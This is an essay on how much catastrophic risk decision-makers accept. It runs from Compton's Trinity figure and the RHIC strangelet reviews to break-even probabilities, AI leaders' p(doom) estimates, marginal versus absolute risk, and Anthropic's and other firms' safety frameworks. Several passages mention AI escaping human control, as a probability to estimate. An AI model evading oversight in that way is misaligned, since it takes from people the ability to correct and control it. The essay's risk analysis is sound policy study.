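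Kent still thinks Compton probably stated the figure. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with the future of humanity. Kent considers the figure worthless as an estimate but informative as a limit, since Compton presumably believed that a risk of about that size was borderline acceptable.

Even that is doubtful. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that Compton said in the same interview that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, that is a limit of zero. The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is a ninth of three in a million.

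Compton's alternatives changed too. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that he and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, felt they had to press on because Germany might build a bomb first. Germany had surrendered by the time of the first test in July 1945. If three in a million was the right limit when stopping risked a Nazi bomb, it was presumably too high by then.

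In Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Bethe says he was completely certain that the atmosphere would not ignite, and worried only about whether the initiator, a part of the bomb he had helped design, would work. He therefore took part in the test with no risk limit in mind and without accepting any risk of catastrophe that he recognised. Compton, if Buck reported him correctly, accepted a risk of nearly three in a million. Someone who knew only that the test went ahead could not have told which of the two men was typical.

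### A collider without a criterion

In 1999 some members of the public worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might destroy the Earth. Its collisions might in theory create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or turning stars into strange matter at any noticeable rate.

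Dar and colleagues concluded that the chance of RHIC rapidly destroying the Earth during its ten-year run was below 1 in 50 million. Busza and colleagues, in the first version of their review, gave several upper bounds, depending on their assumptions. They described one of these, about 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent objects that nobody had decided beforehand how small the probability needed to be. With six billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 50 million amounts to 120 deaths on average, and he doubts that any government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of CERN's panel on the question called this kind of multiplication "absurd". Dar and colleagues had also claimed that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Over that time there would be 50 million ten-year runs, and with a risk of 1 in 50 million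 for each, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

Kent discusses several criteria that someone could have set in advance. The bound of 1 in 50 million, averaged over ten years, is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which is too high to meet any of them.

| Criterion | Highest acceptable risk per year | Bound is too high by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No greater than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid | about 10⁻⁹ | 2 |
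| No more than one expected death in the ten-year run | about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 120 |
| As strict per death as UK rules on radioactive waste | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 million |
| The same, counting future generations | about 10⁻²² | 20 trillion |

The waste rules set a limit of one in a million a year for events that would typically kill about five people. Killing everyone would be roughly a billion times worse, so Kent divides the limit by a billion. He reaches the last row by assuming humanity could otherwise last another billion years, and he admits this step is controversial.

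The limits in the table differ by a factor of ten trillion, so the choice of criterion matters far more than any refinement of the physics. It is also easy to choose a criterion that gives the desired answer. Several people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed the asteroid test as a possible way to justify the bounds. The bound narrowly fails that test in the table, but Kent puts the asteroid risk between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year, and the bound would pass at the higher figure. He is largely unconvinced by the test anyway, since an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent would have a weak defence if it pointed out that many more die of natural causes.

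These figures are upper bounds and do not show that RHIC was dangerous. Kent accepts that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. After he criticised the review, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions of their bounds, said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, and stressed that the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves. That may be so, but later theory can undermine such arguments. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a law article, notes that Frank Wilczek, one of the Brookhaven reviewers, had also explained why present-day accelerators could not make black holes. Advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind that explanation.

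The "comfortable margin" also shows how easily an observer can infer a limit that nobody holds. Taken literally, the phrase means that the reviewers would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Kent thinks they were probably just confused, and he guesses how in a note added in 2015. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would have had only about an e^(−10,000) chance of surviving. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets would be only one, and the Moon would have had an e^(−1), or about 37%, chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

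Some of Kent's critics objected, as Fischhoff might have, that he was ignoring the experiment's benefits. Kent replied that benefits might justify a risk but could never make it negligible, and officials had told the public that the risk was negligible. He wanted people to agree on acceptable bounds well before any hypothetically risky experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

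### The "Compton constant"

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark brought Compton's name into the debate about AI. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* describes a paper by Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who recommend calculating a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark said that the companies building such systems should take responsibility for calculating it rigorously. (The article also repeats the mistaken figure of one in three million.)

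The name is a little misleading, because the Compton constant is a risk estimate, whereas the three in a million in Buck's story was a risk limit. The constant would also be harder to calculate than the risk of igniting the atmosphere, for which physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions. Saunders thinks a theory that allows precise risk estimates is probably impossible for AI.

Aaronson's "Faust parameter" is closer to what Compton reportedly had in mind because it is a limit on acceptable risk. At 2%, it is more than 6,000 times higher than Compton's reported limit, although the two men were considering very different tradeoffs.

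## What a decision to go ahead reveals about probability

Aaronson named his limit, and so did Compton, if Buck quoted him correctly. Most people who decide whether to train or release a frontier model have not, so an observer has to infer their limit from their decisions. The standard tool is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If decision-makers always pick the option with the highest expected value (some don't, and may have good reasons), their choices are evidence of what they believe and what they care about.

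### The break-even probability

Let B be the gain from going ahead if all goes well, and L the loss if going ahead leads to catastrophe. (L stands for a loss here, not a limit.) Both compare the outcome with what would have happened if the company had held back, so both would change if, for instance, a rival would have released a similar model anyway. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of going ahead is

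(1 − p) × B − p × L.

This is positive when

p < B / (B + L).

The fraction on the right is the *break-even probability*. If the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If it would be 999 times as bad, the figure is 0.1%.

Doctors have had the same rule since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. If a drug helps the sick ten times as much as it harms the healthy, the doctor should prescribe it when the probability of disease is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the AI case, holding back a model is the treatment and catastrophe is the disease. Holding back forgoes B if the model is safe and avoids L if it is disastrous, so the threshold is again B/(B + L).

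A doctor can also order a test before deciding, so *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat at once above the upper one.

An AI company usually has this third option too, which makes a decision to go ahead more informative. Suppose that L is 99 times B, and that another round of testing would reduce B by 1% through delay and catch half of all dangerous models, with no false alarms. Skipping the test gains 0.01B but adds an expected loss of p × 0.5 × 99B. Skipping it is worthwhile only if p is below about 1 in 5,000, which is about one-fiftieth of the break-even probability when the only alternative is to hold the model back permanently.

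### One decision, two unknowns

An observer sees the decision, but not p or the ratio of L to B. Rearranging the formula gives

L / B < (1 − p) / p,

so a developer who believes that p is 2% and goes ahead reveals that it values L at less than 49 times B. Without the 2%, the observer can't calculate the 49. Nor can the observer put a figure on p without knowing the ratio. Economists call this an identification problem, because the evidence fits many combinations of beliefs and values and can't pick one out.

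Suppose two companies release similar models on the same day. One thinks its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing mass death, which it considers 5,000 times as bad as the hoped-for gain is good. The other thinks the chance is 10%, and considers mass death only five times as bad as the gain is good. Each company's estimate is below its break-even probability, which is about 1 in 5,000 for the first and 1 in 6 for the second. Most people would feel very differently about the two companies, but couldn't tell which was which from the releases alone.

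With ordinary risks, an observer could try to learn p separately by finding out what odds the company would accept on a side bet. This doesn't work for human extinction because nobody would be left to collect on a winning bet that it would happen.

### The taxi driver's five minutes

Häggström's taxi driver example is a good test of the inference because the probability is known. If the driver maximises expected value, we only have to infer the ratio of the loss, L, to the benefit, B. Jumping the bridge at a 1% risk of killing all four people in the car is worthwhile only if their deaths are less than 99 times as bad as saving them five minutes is good. Each life would then be worth less than 99 × 5 minutes, or eight and a quarter hours, of saved waiting time.

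That is hard to believe. Someone with 40 years left, who valued every minute equally, would break even at a risk of death of about 1 in 4 million. An observer who saw a real taxi jump a bridge would look for another explanation. Perhaps the driver was sure he would make it, and so put the risk far below 1%. Or perhaps he hadn't weighed the risk at all. Häggström describes him as visibly annoyed by the delay, and a limit calculated from a decision made in annoyance would not reflect his actual risk tolerance.

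The passenger's refusal also reveals little, because it shows only that the passenger considers the deaths at least 99 times as bad as the delay, which is true of nearly everyone.

Häggström notes that nobody has a reliable probability to put into the calculation for OpenAI's decision about GPT-5. The possible harm and the possible good are also both much larger than in the taxi case. But he thinks that in both cases the harm is many orders of magnitude greater than the intended good. If the gap were five orders of magnitude, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 100,000, and a developer who thought the risk was anywhere near 1% should stop. Some economic models produce a far smaller gap.

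### How much risk could growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares two futures. In one, consumption per person grows by 2% a year, roughly the rate of US growth over the past 150 years. In the other, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone at the start. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction at which the AI future still has the higher expected value. He counts death as zero, so L is the value of the ordinary future and B is what AI would add to it. His cutoff is therefore the break-even probability.

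The answer depends heavily on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1 (log utility), doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. When γ is 2, that value falls to a quarter of what it was, and when γ is 3, to an eighth.

| γ | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with infinite consumption at once | Cutoff with 10% growth and half the death rate |
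| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth six times a year's consumption, that 1% of people die each year, and that the future counts for slightly less than the present. In the middle row, where γ is 2, his formula values the ordinary future at 325 units and the AI future at 341.7. The possible loss is therefore 325 and the possible gain 16.7, which makes the break-even risk 16.7 divided by 341.7, or 4.9%.

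Even infinite consumption would raise the value only to 350, because when γ is above 1 there is a limit to how good a year of life can be. Halving the death rate raises the value to 458, because average lifespan doubles from 100 to 200 years and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In the model, a death from AI also counts the same as a death from cancer.

Giving the distant future much more weight can lower or raise the cutoff. When Jones does this, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ at 3 falls from 2.6% to 0.9%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 27% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

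In a simpler version of the model, people can run the AI for as many years as they like, with some risk of extinction each year. At 1% a year and log utility, they should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At 2% a year, they should switch it off immediately.

Jones doesn't recommend any of these figures as a limit. He made up the annual risks to illustrate the model, and he left out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse would want lower cutoffs.

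In the table, the cutoff for 10% growth ranges from 1.9% to 57%, a factor of 30, depending on γ and on whether AI extends lives. An observer who used the model to infer a developer's estimate of p would get upper bounds that vary by the same factor.

Even the 1.9% cutoff implies that extinction is only about 52 times as bad as success is good, far less than Häggström's many orders of magnitude. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the gain. Jones compares extinction with a permanent fivefold increase in the growth rate, while Häggström compares it with the benefits of one product.

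US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. By the same valuation, a new coding assistant worth $100 to every American would break even at about a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing them all.

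In that paper, Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. With a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade and his other baseline assumptions, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year. In most of the cases he tries, it is at least 1%, even when he gives no weight to future generations. Jones concludes that society is very probably spending too little. An observer who assumed instead that a society spending much less was maximising expected value would have to conclude that its people thought the risk was tiny or that money couldn't reduce it.

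In a talk that October, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones gave as one reason for this that AI companies do not take into account all the risk they impose on everybody else. A company's own L may therefore be much smaller than society's. He also wondered whether entrepreneurs might not be very risk averse. The cutoffs he gave in the talk were rounder and slightly lower, at 33% for log utility and 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3.

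The gain also depends on timing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that large economic gains will not come until AI can do the vast majority of the tasks that hold growth back. A single weak point, such as the financial system or a virology lab, might be enough for serious harm. If so, an AI model released in the next few years has a smaller B and perhaps a larger p than his earlier model suggests.

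### What AI leaders have said

When decision-makers have published a credence, an observer can calculate a bound on their values. Several AI leaders have given one, usually when asked for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people take "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

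In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the risk of what Scribner calls "a catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". He had been asked about AI destroying humanity, but his answer could also cover much less severe outcomes. The same article reports that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had put his own p(doom) as high as 20%.

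A year later, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Who and when | Probability | Harm | L must be less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | 9B (at 10%) or 3B (at 25%) |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | 3B |
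| Musk, by September 2025 | up to 20% | "p(doom)", not defined further | 4B (at 20%) |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | Human extinction within ten years | 9B |

The last column assumes that each person was choosing between advanced AI and none, chose to go ahead, and maximised expected value. If Amodei's 25% referred to extinction, going ahead would fit Jones's model provided AI halved the death rate or utility was almost logarithmic. If AI brought only faster growth and γ was 2 or 3, 25% would be at least five times the cutoff.

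But none of them faces that choice. Their figures cover AI from every company over many years, while a company decides about one model at a time. Hubinger's estimate may also differ from those of the people who approve Anthropic's releases. And someone can keep building AI while wishing that the whole industry would go more slowly. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an interview published in September 2026, Amodei told CBS News, "We need to slow down."

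Values can also be unusual. In July 2025, after xAI released Grok 4, Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that even if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. He apparently places some value on witnessing even a bad outcome, which most people wouldn't, so his L is a little smaller than theirs.

The credences may be unreliable. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". A bound on L calculated from a guess is no more reliable than the guess. If someone who said 10% could as easily have said 1%, their bound on L could as easily have been 99 times B as nine times B.

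Other leaders have answered only in words, so no bound can be derived from their answers until somebody supplies a number. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that he was optimistic but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

### From one release to many

Suppose that a 10% chance of extinction over ten years came equally from 200 releases, with five companies each releasing four models a year. Each release would then carry a risk of about 1 in 1,900. Whoever approved one would reveal only that they valued L at less than about 1,900 times the gain from that model. (In reality the later models would probably be more capable and carry most of the risk.)

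Twenty independent decisions that each carry a 0.1% risk have a total risk of about 2%. A board that approved all 20 would have revealed each time that it valued L at less than 999 times B, the gain from one model. Treating the 20 as a single decision gives almost the same bound, because the gains add up along with the risks. At a total risk of about 2%, the board must value L at less than about 49.5 times the combined gain of 20B, or 990B. Somebody who maximises expected value can therefore accept 20 small risks about as readily as one.

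This does not hold if the gains overlap. Suppose five companies each release a model that mostly wins customers from the other four. Each company gains B, but the world gains much less than 5B. Each company's risk could then be below its own break-even probability while their combined risk was above the break-even probability for the world.

The risks can also overlap. If all 20 models share one hidden flaw, so that either all of them would cause a catastrophe or none would, the total risk is only 0.1%. The total can't exceed 2%, the sum of the individual risks, no matter how those risks are related.

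A clean record is weak evidence of how large the risks were. The chance of no catastrophe in 20 releases with independent risks is 98% if each risk is 0.1%, and still 67% if each is 2%. Twenty releases without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower figure by less than 1.5 to 1, so an observer who began with no idea which figure was right would still be very unsure.

Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he did not know how anyone could arrive at an estimate such as a 10% chance of extinction. OpenAI continues to build frontier models. If "unacceptable" means that he would accept no risk at all, his break-even probability is zero, and he could go ahead only if he were certain that AI would not cause extinction. If it means that 10% would be too high, his limit is somewhere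 below 10%. OpenAI's decisions don't show which he meant. If the company maximises expected value, they show only that it believes the risk is below B/(B + L) for whatever values it puts on B and L.

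## Marginal and absolute risk

The break-even calculation assumes that holding back is safe, which most frontier developers would dispute. If one of them stopped, the others would keep building similar models and most of the danger would remain. A developer can therefore argue that it accepts only the risk it adds by going ahead. It can also argue that holding back would make things worse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

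### Defining the two risks

For a given catastrophe and period, let R₁ be the probability of the catastrophe if a developer goes ahead, and R₀ the probability if the developer holds back. The *absolute risk* of going ahead is R₁, and the *marginal risk* is R₁ − R₀. The marginal risk is negative if going ahead makes the catastrophe less likely.

R₀ is the baseline, and people choose different ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. These include the models available in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, and easier than measuring absolute risk, but they worry about using competitors as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading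 a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Anthropic also uses "absolute risk" more narrowly, for the residual risk from its own models. If a terrorist uses an Anthropic model but could just as easily have used a rival's, the attack presumably counts towards Anthropic's absolute risk, even though its marginal contribution is zero.

### Five developers

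Suppose four developers are racing to build more capable models, and together they create a 10% chance of human extinction over ten years. A fifth joins, raising the absolute risk to 10.5%. The fifth developer's marginal risk is the half a percentage point it added.

If the five developers are alike, each can argue that the other four would produce a 10% risk without it, so it accepts only half a percentage point. Those half points add up to 2.5, but the total risk is 10.5%, so eight points are not counted by any developer. The table shows where they could come from if the developers had started one at a time (the figures for the first three are also invented).

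| Developers racing | Chance of extinction | Points added by the newest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 7 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9.4% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 10.5% | 0.5 |

The first developer creates most of the risk, and the other four add little. But once all five are racing, each can regard itself as the last to join and so count its own added risk as small.

The fifth developer's decision to go ahead therefore doesn't show that it tolerates a 10.5% risk of extinction. It could only choose between a 10% risk and a 10.5% risk, and it could go ahead while thinking 10% outrageous and wishing somebody would stop all five developers. By the break-even reasoning, going ahead shows only that it considers extinction less than 179 times as bad as its gain is good. An observer who thought it was choosing between 10.5% and zero would have calculated that bound as 8.5 times.

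The developer still has to decide how much added risk is too much. If it would have refused to join at some level of added risk, such as one point or five, it has a limit on marginal risk, though the earlier doubts about whether that limit is a precise number also apply here. Even half a point is not obviously small, since with eight billion people alive it amounts to 40 million expected deaths.

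A developer may instead believe that it lowers the total risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic's founders thought a careful company's existence could reduce the overall risk from AI. If the fifth developer's safety work cut the danger from the other four by one point, the total would be 9.5%, and its marginal risk would be minus half a point. Going ahead would then be consistent with a marginal limit of zero. That conclusion depends on whether the company really has this effect, which its decision to go ahead can't establish.

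### What Anthropic changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It gave no figure for "acceptable", but while the promise stood, each release implied that Anthropic judged the absolute risk from its own models acceptable.

That implication was weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk attributable to it "would be small".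 So the marginal argument was in the policy well before Anthropic made it the main rationale.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, introduced on 24 February 2026, removed the language that had implied the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

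Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too when it announced the new version. It said its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Government action had been slow, and some of the protections Anthropic had envisaged might be impossible for one company to build. The company could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

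Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected some people to be upset. In his personal post *responsible scaling policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but that people could easily get the impression that the commitments meant "binding ourselves to the mast".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, took effect on 8 July and still separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of its critical development work, use AI to search them for problems, and carry out ambitious security research. It recommends that the industry do much more, with each developer making a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a top-tier state, would become significantly more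 likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

A release under this policy no longer implies that Anthropic finds the absolute risk acceptable. The company can say that the risk from the industry is high and still go ahead, partly because its own contribution is limited. In that case it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve Anthropic's periodic public risk assessment, called the Risk Report. These requirements are useful checks, but Anthropic doesn't say how much added risk would be too much.

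An appendix still contains conditional limits on absolute risk. If Anthropic is close to having a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

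*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic said it had met that threshold in November 2026, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

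Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much the collective action problem matters to Anthropic, which will wait two weeks alone but would wait two or three months if its competitors had to do the same.

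### GovAI's verdict

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later came to favor it. They mainly worried that without the pause commitment, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps drawn in regulators, and a real pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. It won't have the same effect if Anthropic publishes a report in which it calls the risk unacceptably high and justifies deployment anyway. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding transparency in return, and thought that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

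They were persuaded because dropping the commitment openly seemed better to them than the alternatives, particularly as Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised more disclosure. Anthropic could have honoured the commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have given the company a reason to understate its marginal risk. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause.

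They describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Both arrangements could lead to the same safeguards when everyone's conduct is known, but otherwise the safeguards depend on the starting point, and the new one is riskier.

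### Other companies' clauses

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Anthropic was one, and the table describes the others.

| Company | How other developers' models could matter |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | It could relax safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
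| Google DeepMind | It could lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model was "critical" only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It measured added capability over existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It measured added capability over public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

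OpenAI attached the most conditions. To relax its safeguards, it would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". That last condition limits marginal risk, but uses the word "meaningfully" instead of a number.

If five companies release interchangeable models and any one of them would enable an attack, Meta's definition, taken literally, has the odd result that none of the five is critical, because the attack doesn't depend on any particular model.

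### Is the counterfactual known?

To know its marginal risk, a company must know what would happen without it. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can usually tell. A company would have to assess a competitor's model and safeguards from the outside, and many safeguards are confidential. Companies can be uncertain even about their own models, which are easier for them to assess. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 without being sure whether the model had crossed one of Anthropic's own capability thresholds.

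Marginal risk also depends on the type of harm. A competitor's unguarded model makes yours redundant to a terrorist only if the terrorist knows about it, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold.

Loss of control is less likely to overlap in this way. They note that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of it, two could double that chance. If the five developers' risks were independent and totalled 10.5%, each would carry about 2.2%, any four would produce about 8.5%, and the fifth would add two percentage points instead of half a point. So a developer that claims to add very little risk is assuming that its models could cause few catastrophes that its rivals' models wouldn't.

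Timing is another difficulty, because "others would build it anyway" may mean they would build it six months later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effect of waits like Anthropic's. They found that waiting 14 days before using each new AI model for AI research would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and waiting 60 days would delay it by 126. The effect is modest because research continues during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

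Converting days of delay into a reduction in risk requires a further judgment. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. The two could agree on the length of a delay and still disagree widely about how much risk it would remove.

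### Do rivals respond?

The half-point figure also depends on the other four developers behaving the same whatever the fifth does. But Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, and concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a release makes competitors rush, its marginal risk should include the risk from their rushing.

Holding back can also change what competitors do. Suppose that if the fifth developer stopped, one other would stop too. Going ahead would then mean five developers instead of three and add 1.1 points, more than twice the original figure. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research partly for this reason, to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

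Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, which is some evidence that a developer can influence its rivals. But copying a safety framework is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind competitors, so rivals might well follow Anthropic on safeguards and still keep developing AI if it stopped. A developer that claims both that it leads the others on safety and that they would continue without it should explain why it can influence their safeguards but not their decision to continue.

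### If everyone reasons this way

Lawfare observes that each frontier lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. At most one of them can be the most careful. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training, but no lab paused. Lawfare says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

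Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US labs and policymakers similarly fear that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China. It also quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

Whether the race really is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the developers' marginal limits. Suppose, using the first table, that each will add up to one point of extinction risk. With four rivals racing, joining adds half a point, so each goes ahead. With no rivals, joining adds seven points, so each holds back. The same limit therefore permits a world in which all five race and one in which nobody does, and developers who trusted each other could choose the safer one. (Being alone at the frontier would probably also be more profitable, which might raise the limit.)

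Now suppose each developer is willing to add as much as eight percentage points of risk. Each goes ahead whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer no race to a total risk of 10.5%, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Conditional promises like those in Anthropic's appendix could solve the problem when the limit is one point, but at eight points somebody would have to enforce an agreement.

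Williams and colleagues give a case from tort law in which every defendant can make the marginal argument. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable. The mines jointly caused the illness, although none of them made a marginal difference.

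Small increases in risk can also add up, which Williams and colleagues compare to slowly boiling a frog. If companies compare each new model only with those already on the market, every release can pass the same test while total risk keeps rising. A fixed baseline prevents this, and Anthropic suggests one for novel chemical and biological weapons, comparing a model's help with what people could do using only the best AI models of 2023.

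A developer can also set a limit on absolute risk. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping is hard to reconcile with purely marginal reasoning, since rivals would presumably still be building. His commitment sounds more like a limit on absolute risk, though he doesn't say what the limit is.

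## What companies disclose when they rate risk in words

Companies publish safety frameworks and, more recently, assessments of their own models, so anyone can check the claim that companies hide how much risk they accept.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most companies also said they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate".

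A company could have done better without stating a probability, because a measurable condition can be qualitative. For example, it could have promised not to release a model if an untrained person could use it to make a listed pathogen despite every safeguard. An outsider could test whether the company had kept that promise.

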